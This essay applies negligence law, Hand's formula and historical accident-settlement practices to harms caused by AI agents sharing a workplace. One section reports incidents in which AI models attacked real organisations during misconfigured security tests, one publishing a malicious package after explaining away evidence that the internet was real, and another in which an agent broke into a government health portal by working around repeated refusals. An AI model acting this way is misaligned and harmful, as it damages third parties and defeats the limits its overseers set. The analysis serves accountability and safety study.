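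Courts adjust the standard of care for some differences in capability. They compare a child with a reasonably careful child of the same age, intelligence and experience, unless the child was doing something dangerous that normally only adults do, such as driving. They compare a blind pedestrian with a careful blind pedestrian. Experts must use any extra skill and knowledge they have, so courts compare a surgeon with other surgeons. But courts don't lower the standard for adults with poor judgment.

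A courier without a camera is like the blind pedestrian, and a courier that misjudges what its camera shows is like the farmer. But a blind person who drives a car is careless no matter how well he steers. An operator could likewise be careless in assigning a job that needs a camera to a courier without one.

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula, in a case about a barge that broke loose and sank while its attendant was away. If B is the cost of a precaution, P the probability of an accident and L the loss it would cause, care is due when

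B < P × L.

The right-hand side is the expected loss. Strictly, P should be how much the precaution reduces the probability, since a precaution that makes no difference isn't worth taking.

### Two couriers and a shelf of glass

Suppose the depot has an old courier and a new one, and both drive past a shelf of glassware worth 1,000. On one trip in twenty, the courier's load is heavy enough that the vibration has a 2% chance of making the glass fall. The other trips are safe. A detour removes the risk.

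The new courier can recognise a dangerous trip. The old courier can't tell which trips are dangerous, so it gives every trip the average probability, 0.02/20 = 0.001. The burden of a detour is 1 for the new courier and 5 for the old one. The table applies Hand's formula to a dangerous trip.

| Courier and estimate | Probability | Expected loss | Cost of detour | Is care due? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
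| New courier, own estimate | 0.02 | 20 | 1 | Yes |
| Old courier, own estimate | 0.001 | 1 | 5 | No |
| Old courier, new courier's estimate | 0.02 | 20 | 5 | Yes |

If the old courier skips the detour and breaks the glass, it was negligent by the new courier's estimate but not by its own. Over many trips, the old courier would break the glass about as often as it expected, so its estimate wasn't a blunder. Always taking the detour wouldn't help either, because twenty detours would cost 100 and prevent an expected loss of only 20.

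The courier and the storekeeper could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about whether the courier was careless, so they need a rule about whose estimate counts.

### Whose foresight should count?

One option is to judge each agent by its own estimates and costs. No agent is then required to do the impossible, but ignorance is rewarded. Suppose the old courier's operator could fit a sensor that recognises dangerous trips, at a cost of 10 for every twenty trips. The courier would then make one detour, bringing the total cost to 15 and preventing an expected loss of 20, so the sensor is worth buying. But an operator that buys it pays 15, while one that doesn't pays nothing and leaves the storekeeper to bear the loss of the broken glass.

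Negligence law partly closes this gap by treating a failure to find out about a danger as careless in itself. A judge could apply Hand's formula to the decision not to buy the sensor, but would still have to know what risks the agent really estimated. An agent that expected to be judged this way would have a reason to understate the risks it saw.

A second option is to judge the old courier by what couriers of its kind normally foresee. Suppose most of them run a free weight check, which would have given a probability of 0.008 on this trip. The expected loss is then 8, more than the cost of the detour, so a courier that had switched off the check was negligent. Under this standard, an operator can't gain by making its courier worse than others of its kind.

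Deciding which agents belong in the same class is difficult. If the class is all agents running the courier's model, an operator can keep using an old model to be held to an easier standard. The law generally holds children who drive to the adult standard, which suggests defining the class by the job instead, so that any agent carrying goods past glass must meet the standard for that work. An unusually weak agent may be unable to meet it, but its operator can give it other work.

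The strictest option is to judge everyone by the best agent available. The old courier's operator would then expect to pay 20 for every twenty trips without a sensor, so it would buy one that cost 10. But if the sensor cost 30, going without it would be cheaper, and the operator would have to pay for accidents it couldn't sensibly have prevented. For the weaker agent, this is close to strict liability, except that it also judges the agent careless.

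The best-agent standard would also become stricter whenever a developer released a better model. Judging the old courier by the new courier's costs as well as its estimates would be wasteful. On a trip with an expected loss of 3, the old courier would have to spend 5 on a detour because the new one could take the same detour for 1.

For a shared depot, a standard based on the job seems the best compromise. The two companies could set it before any accident, and each could decide whether its agent was good enough for the work.

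### Judging after the accident

People who know that an accident happened tend to exaggerate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested this in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*. They asked some participants whether a city should take a precaution against flooding, and told others that a flood had happened and asked whether the city had been negligent to go without the precaution. Three quarters of the first group thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the precaution, but most of the second group found the city negligent.

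Even a judge without this bias could misuse what the accident reveals. Suppose the old courier starts work beside a different shelf. It thinks the shelf has a 90% chance of being sturdy, with an accident risk of 0.001 per trip, and a 10% chance of being shaky, with a risk of 0.02. The average risk is 0.0029, so the expected loss per trip is 2.9 and a detour at 5 isn't worth making.

Then the glass falls. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the shelf is shaky rises to

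(0.1 × 0.02) / (0.1 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.001) = 0.69.

The expected loss for another trip is now about 14. The courier should use this figure from now on, but a judge who applied it to the trip that broke the glass would wrongly find the courier negligent.

One safeguard is to have the agent log its risk estimate before it acts. Another is to give the information the agent had to a reviewer who doesn't know what happened, and ask how likely an accident was. The reviewer could be a copy of the agent if the question is what an agent of that kind could have foreseen.

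### Warning the weaker agent

A warning can settle the disagreement about foresight before anything breaks. Suppose the storekeeper has the sensor and knows which trips are dangerous. Warning the old courier takes almost no effort and lets it spend 5 to avoid an expected loss of 20. If the courier ignores a credible warning, it is negligent under all three standards, because its own estimate is now 0.02.

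Having the stronger agent take the precaution may cost even less. If the storekeeper can move the glass for 1, neither agent needs to spend 5 on a detour. The courier could pay the storekeeper 2 to move it, leaving the storekeeper 1 better off and saving the courier 3.

English and American law rarely require strangers to protect each other, but some relationships create a duty. For example, a landowner may have to warn guests about a hidden danger, and a manufacturer may have to warn customers. Agents that share a depot every day have a closer relationship than strangers, so a duty to warn seems reasonable.

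The duty would need limits. The storekeeper might send a warning on every trip to protect itself from blame, and the courier would have to spend 100 on twenty detours or start ignoring the warnings. A dishonest storekeeper could invent dangers to keep the courier out of its way, and the courier would struggle to check them. The courier's operator might also stop improving the courier's sensors if it could always rely on the storekeeper's.

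### Who is liable for an AI agent?

The courier has no money of its own, so somebody else has to pay for the harm its carelessness causes. Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that the people and companies that design, train and use AI should be responsible. In their view, current AI programs don't have intentions as people do, so a law that requires intent could leave victims with no one to hold liable. They want the law to presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and to hold the people behind it to objective standards such as reasonable care.

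Ayres and Balkin also say that, in general, nobody should get a lighter duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI. This gives the depot a minimum standard. If a human driver would have heard the glass rattling, the old courier's operator can't be excused because the courier has no microphone. That minimum doesn't settle what to expect of an agent that foresees more than any human driver, but the rule for experts suggests that such an agent should use what it knows.

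Under their proposal, each company's duty depends on its role, such as training a model, adapting it or offering it to the public. For design, they favour the risk-utility test from product liability, which resembles Hand's formula because it weighs a design's risks against its benefits. Developers may have to warn users of a danger, but a warning doesn't excuse a careless design. The care required of users can change as models improve. For now, someone who asks a chatbot about a person's crimes should check the answer before publishing it, but users might reasonably rely on a future model that rarely invents facts.

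In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) are more willing to treat an AI's conduct as intentional. They propose factors for deciding when the law should do so, without making the AI a legal person. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose designing agents to obey human laws. Such an agent would have to work out what reasonable care requires before it acts, which the old courier can't do if it doesn't know which trips are dangerous.

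Finding the responsible person is also difficult. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) summarises a paper in which Shruti Rajagopalan argues that enforcement matters more than legal personhood. Corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have had legal personhood, but they acted through human officeholders who could be found, questioned and replaced. An AI agent may have no identifiable human behind it.

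Agency law, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf, offers a different test of foresight. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, explain that an agent's authority includes whatever it "reasonably understands" the task to require when it acts. In one example, a human agent with a $100 limit spends $150 on a delivery and may have to pay the extra $50. Legal penalties don't discipline a software agent this way. They also mention a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43. The test guards against hindsight because it considers what the agent could understand at the time. But it mainly settles what an agent may do for its principal, not how much care it owes a stranger.

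### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Two disclosures from 2026 raised these questions about real AI agents. In both cases, agents caused the harm, but people and companies complained about it and explained it. Because neither case involved a dispute between AI agents, the two are evidence about foresight and care rather than about conflicting norms for excusing harm.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The exercises required the models to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

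In four runs, the model Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. Another model, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

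Anthropic at first said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. It said the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulations. This resembles the excuse of a courier that crushed full crates because its inventory listed them as empty.

In a later assessment, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, and said its earlier claims about the models' beliefs had been too strong. It now blamed recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model explains away inconvenient evidence.

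Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computer's clock showed 2026. When Anthropic's researchers later gave fresh copies of the model individual results from the run, without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system.

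Mythos 5 made an honest mistake if we judge it by the belief it wrote down. Running fresh copies of the same model comes close to directly testing what agents of its kind could have foreseen. Those copies often recognised the evidence Mythos 5 had dismissed, so it was careless by the standard of its class. When the researchers edited the run to make the danger clearer, it generally continued until the evidence was unambiguous, which supports calling it reckless.

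Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but wrongly assumed that the exercise included it. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it attacked much less often. Listing the permitted targets in the instructions might therefore have prevented the harm with almost no effort.

Newer models would not have been a safe choice either. In a simulation based on these incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic cautions that its simulation may not predict real behaviour.

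Whether the developer took enough care is a separate question. Anthropic acknowledged that it and Irregular could have checked every route to the internet beforehand, watched the tests live and reviewed the records more thoroughly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier the company added afterwards, which blocks a model's action, ends the task and alerts a person if the model unexpectedly gets internet access. Anthropic didn't publish what these precautions cost, so outsiders can't apply Hand's formula. Still, it was testing how well its models could break into computers, so it had good reason to check that they couldn't reach real ones.

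These precautions may look more obvious now than they did at the time. *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, an alert from the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, notes that Anthropic's disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. It says that two disclosures don't establish an industry pattern but do show that the risk is no longer hypothetical. A developer that leaves a similar test connected to the internet will now find it harder to call the result unforeseeable.

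The affected organisations' accounts are mostly missing. Anthropic didn't name them, and the first two it contacted hadn't noticed the intrusions, so Anthropic's reports are the main source on the harm they suffered. METR has agreed to investigate independently. Mythos 5 had no information about one victim, a security company, until the company's scanner ran the package. Negligence law usually requires that somebody could have foreseen the kind of harm, not the exact victim, so this doesn't make the harm unforeseeable.

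### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent was internal, lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and had the task of researching medical spending. The affected party gave its own account of the incident.

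OpenAI told Information Age that its models "took actions we did not intend" while looking up answers, and that it found no evidence of access to patient records. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, stressed that the portal had repeatedly blocked the agent. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, he says the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". His deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor. Officials said the agent wrote files to an internal server, according to AI Incident Database's *Services Australia*, while OpenAI mentioned one small test file in its email to the government.

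The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary inquiry in October and called the breach accidental. OpenAI may not have intended the breach, but the agent got in by working around refusals. As with the attack on Hugging Face, the harm could be an accident for the developer but not for the agent. Under Ayres and Balkin's proposal, the word "accidental" would matter less than whether OpenAI took reasonable care when it ran this agent on the open internet.

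Hindsight could distort that judgment. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) says this could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, and it happened before the disclosures about Hugging Face and Anthropic's tests. But OpenAI knew far more than the Australian government about what its unreleased model could do and which safeguards the model lacked. Under the rule for experts, that knowledge would count against OpenAI.

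OpenAI's delay in warning Australia is harder to excuse. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August but didn't email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until 10 September. The weakness let anyone give the server instructions without a password, so another intruder could have found it during those four weeks. Sending an email takes little effort, so under Hand's formula even a small chance of another intruder finding the weakness would have justified sending one at once. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had learned it was "better to inform, even with partial information".

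The government could have taken more care too. OpenAI sent its warning to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and Services Australia took almost 36 hours to notice it and another four days to confirm the weakness. Albanese said the investigation would also examine why the government's systems had missed the breach in June.

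## How have people stopped accidents from starting feuds and wars?

A shared standard of care does little to prevent feuds and wars unless somebody applies it before the injured side strikes back. Communities have tried having a local court set a payment, or having the offender's own group discipline him. Governments have tried reporting their accidents at once, or paying the victims while denying fault.

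### Compensation among the Enga

The Enga are a farming people of about 500,000 in the highlands of Papua New Guinea. They live in clans of roughly 300 to 1,000 members that have often fought their neighbours. In *The role of third parties in norm enforcement in customary courts*, Wiessner (2020) analysed 333 cases from three village courts. A panel of magistrates, usually respected local men, hears each dispute outdoors for one to three hours, in front of 30 to more than 200 people.

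Most of the property damage in these cases came from pigs that got into gardens. Sometimes the gardener had not fenced the plot properly, and sometimes the pig's owner had left it untied, hoping it would feed for free next door. The magistrates may visit the garden to value the damage, and they set a payment that covers the loss. They add nothing for negligence, because an extra charge could make them look biased, so they don't need to find out what the owner intended. According to Wiessner, the Enga usually ignore intent when they settle on a payment, and expect amends even for accidental harm.

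This is strict liability, and both sides expect it. In 112 of 311 cases, one or both parties accepted responsibility at the hearing, and most of the argument was about what had happened or how much to pay. The Enga courts rarely face a defendant who says that an accident creates no debt, as the trading company apparently did at Angoon.

The courts don't use force. The magistrates didn't call the police or recommend jail in any of the 333 cases, and they checked on payment only if somebody complained, which happened twice. Relatives and neighbours press the offender to pay and contribute to the payment. Wiessner followed up 42 cases and found that the offender's side paid more than the court had ordered in 27 of them and less in ten. In three others, the parties settled privately for far more than the court could have ordered. Nobody paid less than the court had ordered after an assault, where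 a resentful victim could be dangerous, and nine of the assault payments exceeded the order by an average of 93%.

The evidence that these payments prevent retaliation is weaker. In 153 of the 333 cases, somebody had already responded with violence before the dispute reached the court, so the court could at most have prevented further retaliation. Both parties were satisfied with the decision in only 56% of cases. The study also has no comparison group of similar disputes that never went to court. Accidental deaths go to a higher customary court, which handles conflicts between groups. It heard 36 cases of accidental death or third-degree murder and 20 claims for traffic deaths, but the study doesn't report their outcomes.

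The village courts, which the government set up in 1984, did not prevent later wars among the Enga. Fighters began using shotguns and semiautomatic rifles in 1990, and the wars of the next 20 years killed 4,816 people, according to *How tribal courts can end war* (2012). The fighting later declined, and IIRP, a graduate school for restorative justice, gives three explanations from interviews with the Enga: people were tired and impoverished by war, the churches supported men who refused to fight, and the village courts restored good relations between clans. All three happened over the same period, so nobody can say how much the courts contributed. The decline didn't last everywhere. In February 2024, fighting between Enga tribes killed dozens of men in a single day.

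### When cattle no longer settled a death

Among the western Dinka of South Sudan, a killer's family traditionally paid cattle to the dead man's family. His relatives used the cattle as a bride price, and the new wife had children with one of his kinsmen. Those children legally counted as the dead man's. A religious leader sacrificed an ox, and the two families divided the meat to mark the peace. Accidental killings still required payment, but fewer cattle than deliberate ones.

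British-era officials made these payments part of the law that local chiefs applied in their courts, and made it an offence to refuse compensation and take revenge instead. They also set standard rates, so the payment no longer depended on the price of a bride. By 2013, compensation for a killing was 31 cattle, while an ordinary bride price in the Gogrial area was between 50 and 100. Politicians enriched by oil money had driven bride prices up, and some paid as many as 400. Thirty-one cattle could no longer secure a valued wife for the dead man, and giving them up hardly hurt a family that owned thousands.

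Families often accepted cattle as compensation and still wanted revenge. One chief received compensation after a soldier shot his daughter at a pupils' demonstration, but said he would rather the soldier were killed. Payment sometimes only delayed the feud by a generation, because the dead man's children had a duty to avenge him. That duty also fell on any children whose mother had joined the family with the help of the compensation.

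In 2012 a state governor set up a special court for a series of clan clashes but limited it to unintentional killings. Deliberate killings had to go to the High Court, which favoured the death penalty. The paramount chief in charge expected executions to cause more revenge, so he ruled that attackers who gave a warning had not intended to kill, even if they then shot to kill, because their main aim was to steal cattle. He stretched the definition of an accident because compensation was available only for accidents.

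The courts depended on a government that both sides recognised, but the Dinka and their Nuer neighbours had no such government during the civil war. In 2014 some young Nuer men killed a Dinka hunter near the front line. His family crossed into Nuer territory to ask for cattle as compensation, and the killer's family replied that the war had cancelled any such debt. The killing was deliberate rather than accidental, but the families still disagreed about a norm, namely whether a killing in wartime requires compensation. The Nuer chiefs heard the case in secret, because the rebel authorities wanted no part in it, and ordered the payment. The dead man's mother came from a Nuer family, which gave his relatives a reason to prefer compensation to a feud.

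That case is encouraging but unusual. Most evidence about the Dinka payments comes from interviews and observation, and nobody has counted how many feuds they ended. Still, the system's decline suggests a risk in any fixed payment. Even if both sides agree that an accident requires 31 cattle, the payment can fail if the price of what it was meant to replace has doubled.

### Groups that punish their own members

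The political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin asked in *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation* (1996) how two ethnic groups can keep the peace without a court that has authority over both. In their model, people deal with members of their own group and with outsiders. They know which members of their own group they can trust, but if an outsider cheats them, they know only which group he belongs to.

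Fearon and Laitin found two kinds of equilibrium, meaning a pattern of behaviour that nobody can gain by abandoning alone. In a spiral equilibrium, one person's offence leads everyone in the victim's group to stop cooperating with everyone in the offender's group, and fear of this breakdown deters offences. In an in-group policing equilibrium, the victim's group ignores the offence and keeps cooperating because it expects the offender's own group to identify and punish him.

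Both threats can deter deliberate cheating, but they have very different effects after an accident. Suppose two villages have 50 people each, and each person deals with one member of the other village every day. As at the depot, each pair gains 4 in total when both people help. If one act of help in a thousand fails by accident, then with 100 acts a day there will be an accident about every ten days.

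If each accident stops all dealings between the villages for ten days, the loss is 50 × 4 × 10 = 2,000, and the villages would spend about half their time cut off from each other even though nobody ever cheated. If the offender's own neighbours instead refuse to deal with him for ten days, and he would have dealt with one of them each day, the loss is 4 × 10 = 40. The difference grows with the size of the groups. Two villages of 500 would have an accident on most days, and stopping all dealings for ten days after each one would keep them cut off about 86% of the time.

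Policing also prevents feuds between villages when the verdict is wrong. If the village punishes an innocent villager of its own, he has a grievance against his own village, but the other village has no reason to retaliate.

The arrangement can still break down if villages disagree about whether to excuse accidents. If the offender's village excuses the accident and does nothing, a strict village next door might stop ignoring such offences.

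Among the Enga, an offender's relatives and neighbours help him pay the victim, whatever they think of his intentions. This gives them some control over him afterwards, because they can refuse to help again. A first accident therefore costs him fairly little, but he may have to pay more himself if he keeps causing harm. In three of the 42 cases that Wiessner followed up, nobody helped, because the person was stingy, uncooperative or a repeat offender. In the past, families sometimes cut the hamstrings of relatives who were repeatedly dangerous.

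This relies on the offender's dependence on his neighbours, so it works badly on somebody who can leave. The evidence that it prevents feuds is also limited. Fearon and Laitin supported their model with a range of historical examples, which can show that groups have behaved this way but not how many accidents would otherwise have led to fighting.

### Telling the other side at once

The government of a nuclear power might have only minutes to decide whether an explosion or a missile is an attack. On 30 September 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on accidents that could lead to nuclear war. Each promised to tell the other immediately about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation, and to try to make any weapon involved harmless. They also promised to report unidentified objects on their missile-warning systems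 if these could create a risk of war, and to announce in advance any planned launch of a missile that would fly beyond their territory towards the other country. Urgent messages would go over the hotline between the two capitals.

The agreement helps settle factual disagreement by letting a government find out that an explosion was an accident. It doesn't specify what that government may do in response or whether anybody owes compensation, and no court or inspector enforces it. Each side has a strong reason to report its own accident, because the other side could bomb it if it stays silent. But a side that attacked on purpose also has a reason to claim the attack was an accident. The agreement can therefore help an honest warning arrive sooner, but it doesn't give the other side more reason to believe it.

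It is hard to tell whether the agreement ever prevented a war. No nuclear weapon has detonated by accident, so its most important promise has not been fully tested. In October 1986, an explosion crippled a Soviet missile submarine near Bermuda, and Mikhail Gorbachev informed Ronald Reagan within about a day. The notice was useful, but nothing suggests that Reagan would have attacked without it.

American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other for years, and in May 1967 an American destroyer, the Walker, collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days. The incidents-at-sea agreement, signed in Moscow on 25 May 1972, set rules for the two navies' ships when they met on the high seas. They had to keep clear of each other's formations, use agreed signals and avoid simulating attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers. The navies also agreed to exchange information about collisions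 and meet every year to discuss how the rules were working.

The rules also dealt with part of the normative disagreement, because they gave both sides the same standard of care. After a near miss, naval officers could ask whether a captain had followed the rules instead of arguing about what the rules should be. The rules were enforced mainly through reciprocity, since a navy that let its captains break them could expect the other navy to do the same.

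The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones called the agreement *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* in 1985, and it is the best case for a written standard between rivals. But relations between the superpowers were improving when they signed it, which could also have made captains more careful. The agreement also left a dispute unresolved over innocent passage, the right of ships to cross a country's coastal waters peacefully. In February 1988, two American warships claimed this right as they sailed through Soviet territorial waters in the Black Sea. The Soviet government denied that they had it there, and its ships deliberately bumped them. Better communication couldn't settle the dispute, because both governments knew what had happened but disagreed about the law. They settled it in 1989 by publishing a joint interpretation of the rules on innocent passage.

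### India's missile

On 9 March 2022, an Indian cruise missile flew into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. Pakistan's military described the intrusion publicly the next day, and India admitted on 11 March that it had fired the missile by accident during maintenance.

Pakistan had already held back for two days when India admitted that the launch was an accident. Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile at India but held off because an early assessment suggested that something had gone wrong. It also reported that India didn't use the hotline between the two countries' senior commanders. If this is accurate, Pakistan decided not to retaliate based on its own reading of the evidence, before India explained the launch. A single unarmed missile, with no other sign of an attack, didn't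 look much like the start of a war.

The two countries had agreed in 2007 to tell each other about accidents with nuclear weapons, but that agreement didn't clearly cover a conventional missile. Agreements that list accidents in advance can easily omit one that later happens.

India's explanation didn't end the dispute either. Pakistan questioned how such a launch was possible and asked for a joint investigation, but India held its own. In August 2022 the Indian government dismissed three air force officers, saying they had departed from standard procedures. This was almost exactly what Fearon and Laitin call in-group policing. Pakistan rejected the outcome as inadequate and repeated its demand for a joint inquiry. It had no way to check whether India had punished the right people or fixed the fault.

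Pakistan still didn't retaliate, which shows that a state can leave a complaint unresolved without fighting over it. But its restraint doesn't show that the late notice was harmless. If the missile had hit a crowded building, Pakistan would have had much less reason to wait.

The United States and China may soon have to decide what a similar arrangement for AI should cover. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Washington announced a channel for AI incidents on 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. China's statement calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The next exchange is due by November. The channel is too new to have a record. The Indian case shows that a hotline doesn't help if nobody uses it, so the channel's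 value will depend on which incidents the two governments agree to report and how quickly they report them.

### Paying for Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The United States said the crew had mistaken the airliner for an attacking fighter. Iran didn't accept this as an excuse and called the attack a crime. The two governments disagreed about the facts, including whether the crew could honestly have made such a mistake, and about whether such a mistake would free the United States from responsibility.

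Within days, Reagan offered to compensate the victims' families *ex gratia*, a voluntary payment that admits no legal duty. Iran instead sued in the International Court of Justice in 1989. The two countries settled in February 1996, before the court had ruled. The United States expressed deep regret and, without accepting legal liability, agreed to pay the families of the Iranian victims $61.8 million, with $300,000 for each victim who had earned a wage and $150,000 for each who had not. The payment was part of a $131.8 million package that also settled unrelated claims, and Iran dropped its case.

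The settlement resolved neither disagreement. The United States could still say it had made an excusable mistake, and Iran that it had been wronged. They needed to agree only on the amount, which is much easier than agreeing on what the crew believed. The lawsuit helped bring about the deal because each side risked losing in court. Once the money was paid and the case withdrawn, neither government had much left to enforce.

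The compensation for the airliner is poor evidence that payment prevents retaliation, because it came seven and a half years after the shooting, when any immediate danger of a military response was long gone. In July 1988 Iran was exhausted by its war with Iraq, and it accepted a ceasefire about two weeks after the airliner was destroyed. That exhaustion probably did more to restrain Iran than the hope of compensation.

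A payment without an admission also leaves the two sides free to interpret the accident differently, so later acts can revive the grievance. In 1990 the captain of the Vincennes received the Legion of Merit for his service in command of the ship. Many Iranians saw this as a reward for killing 290 people, though the American navy could regard it as a routine end-of-tour award.

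## Would a shared accident procedure work between AI agents?

The Iran Air settlement let both governments keep their own view of the shooting, but it took more than seven years. Two companies that share a depot could agree on a similar payment before anything breaks, along with rules for reporting and judging accidents. Nobody seems to have tested such a procedure between agents that disagree about when to excuse accidents, so the only support for it comes from the depot model and from existing protocols, which mostly deal with disputed purchases.

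### The steps

The table sets out a procedure that the two companies could adopt.

| Step | Rule at the depot | Disagreement it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate notice | An agent that may have caused harm tells the other at once | Factual: the victim hears of a possible accident before it assumes an attack |
| Suspended retaliation | Both agents keep helping each other until the case closes | Neither, but it stops both kinds from producing new offences |
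| Preserved evidence | Both companies stop deleting relevant logs and footage | Factual, including how much care the agent took |
| Provisional no-fault payment | The offender's company pays the listed value of the harm without admitting wrongdoing | Normative: whether an accident creates a debt |
| Neutral decision | An outsider works out what happened and applies the rule that the companies chose | Factual and normative |
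| Capped remedy | A reported accident never costs more than the harm it did | Normative: how large the remedy should be |
| Finality | After one appeal, neither side may reply to the remedy | Normative: whether the remedy is itself an offence |

Neither agent has to give up its norm, since both norms allow payment. The courier's company agreed to the payment in advance, so the courier has no reason to treat it as a deliberate taking.

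The storekeeper also receives the payment before the neutral has checked whether the battery failed, and returns it if, for example, a third agent turns out to have hidden the crates.

### The battery failure again

Suppose the courier's battery fails, costing the storekeeper 3, and each agent lets a harm pass only 10% of the time. Without a procedure, this leads to nine retaliations on average. The storekeeper goes first, so it makes slightly more of them (4.737) than the courier does (4.263). Each retaliation costs its target 3 and saves the other agent 1, so the expected losses are

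courier: 3 × 4.737 − 4.263 ≈ 9.9

storekeeper: 3 × 4.263 − 4.737 ≈ 8.1.

If the courier's company instead pays 3 and both agents keep helping, the courier is better off than in the spiral by about 6.9 and the storekeeper by about 11.1.

The same payment discourages faked accidents. A courier gains 1 by deliberately leaving the crates where they are, so a payment of 3 makes this unprofitable as long as the storekeeper notices at least a third of such harms. Nobody has to prove what the courier intended, and unlike retaliation, the payment destroys nothing.

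If the storekeeper noticed only one harm in ten, the payment would have to be 10 to deter faking. That is slightly more than the courier would lose in the spiral, so the courier would have little reason to accept it.

The procedure is worth less to agents that already handle accidents well. A norm-adaptive courier that recognised the storekeeper's rule would accept a single retaliation, losing 3 while the storekeeper saved 1. The procedure would leave the storekeeper only 2 better off than this, and the courier no better off. If each agent instead let a third of harms go unpunished, the courier would lose 2.8 on average from the retaliation, slightly less than the payment.

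The courier might still join, because under the procedure it would also receive a payment when the storekeeper causes an accident. Currently, when the storekeeper's wrapping machine jams, the courier bears the loss of 3 itself. If both agents cause accidents equally often, the payments cancel out.

If each agent causes half of the accidents, the procedure saves an average of 9 per accident, because only the courier's accidents start spirals. Using the procedure would be worse than allowing the retaliation if notices, storage and hearings cost more than that per accident.

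### When a payment of 3 isn't enough

The calculation assumes that a payment of 3 makes up for the harm. If the courier destroyed the only copy of the storekeeper's customer records, no payment would bring them back. Paying might still prevent retaliation, but the companies would do better to spend the money on backups.

Deliberate harm can also be worth far more than 1 to the courier. If neglecting the crates let it finish another customer's job worth 10, it would pay 3 and keep 7 every time. The cap therefore can't cover deliberate harm, so the neutral must sometimes judge intent, which is difficult. The neutral could do this less often by first checking what the courier gained. If the courier gained less than it could expect to pay, it had little financial reason to cause the harm on purpose.

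The threat of a payment works only on a company that can pay. An operator could put its courier into a separate firm with almost no assets and let that firm go bankrupt after a serious accident. To prevent this, each company could leave a deposit with a third party. A deposit of 9 would cover three battery failures, and the depot could bar any courier whose company didn't top it up.

The companies may also disagree about how much the harm cost. They could list prices in advance, as the procedure assumes, but a storekeeper that sets its own prices has a reason to exaggerate. Charging it for storage in proportion to the prices it declares would discourage this. For anything not on the list, each side could propose a figure and the neutral would have to pick one of the two, as in American baseball's salary arbitration. The neutral would then be likely to reject an extreme figure.

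### What current protocols provide

A2A (Agent2Agent) is a protocol that lets one company's agent hand a task to another's. More than 150 organisations support it (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). The first agent can follow the task's status but can't see the second agent's tools, memory or plan.

Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists the requests agents can make under A2A, such as sending a message or cancelling a task. None of them is for reporting a harm or opening a dispute. If the courier couldn't move the crates, it could mark the task as failed and attach an explanation. If it moved them but broke some glass on the way, the task would probably count as completed.

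However, an A2A agent can publish an extension to the protocol and require its partners to comply with it. The storekeeper could publish the accident procedure this way, so the courier would know about it before the first accident. According to *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026), nobody had proposed or built an extension for governing groups of agents by June 2026.

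Kang and Diponegoro compared A2A and four other protocols. None specified when an agent should pass a decision to a person, and only two provided even part of what an auditor would need to reconstruct a decision. The comparison covers written specifications, so companies could still build these features themselves.

Laws on reporting AI incidents serve to inform public authorities, not the injured party. The European Union's AI Act gives providers of high-risk systems up to 15 days to report most kinds of serious incident, and California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report critical safety incidents. These reports would arrive too late to stop agents that retaliate every day.

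Payment protocols provide better evidence. AP2, a protocol for purchases made by agents, uses signed records of what the user authorised and what the agent bought. AP2's specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, lets both sides use these records in a dispute, but doesn't cover how to resolve the dispute or how long to keep the records.

*Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis, adds that rules requiring companies to delete data can destroy this evidence, and that an AP2 signature may identify the platform that ran an agent but not the customer whose data influenced the agent's decision. The depot's companies would therefore need to agree on which evidence to keep after an accident and whose name to attach to it.

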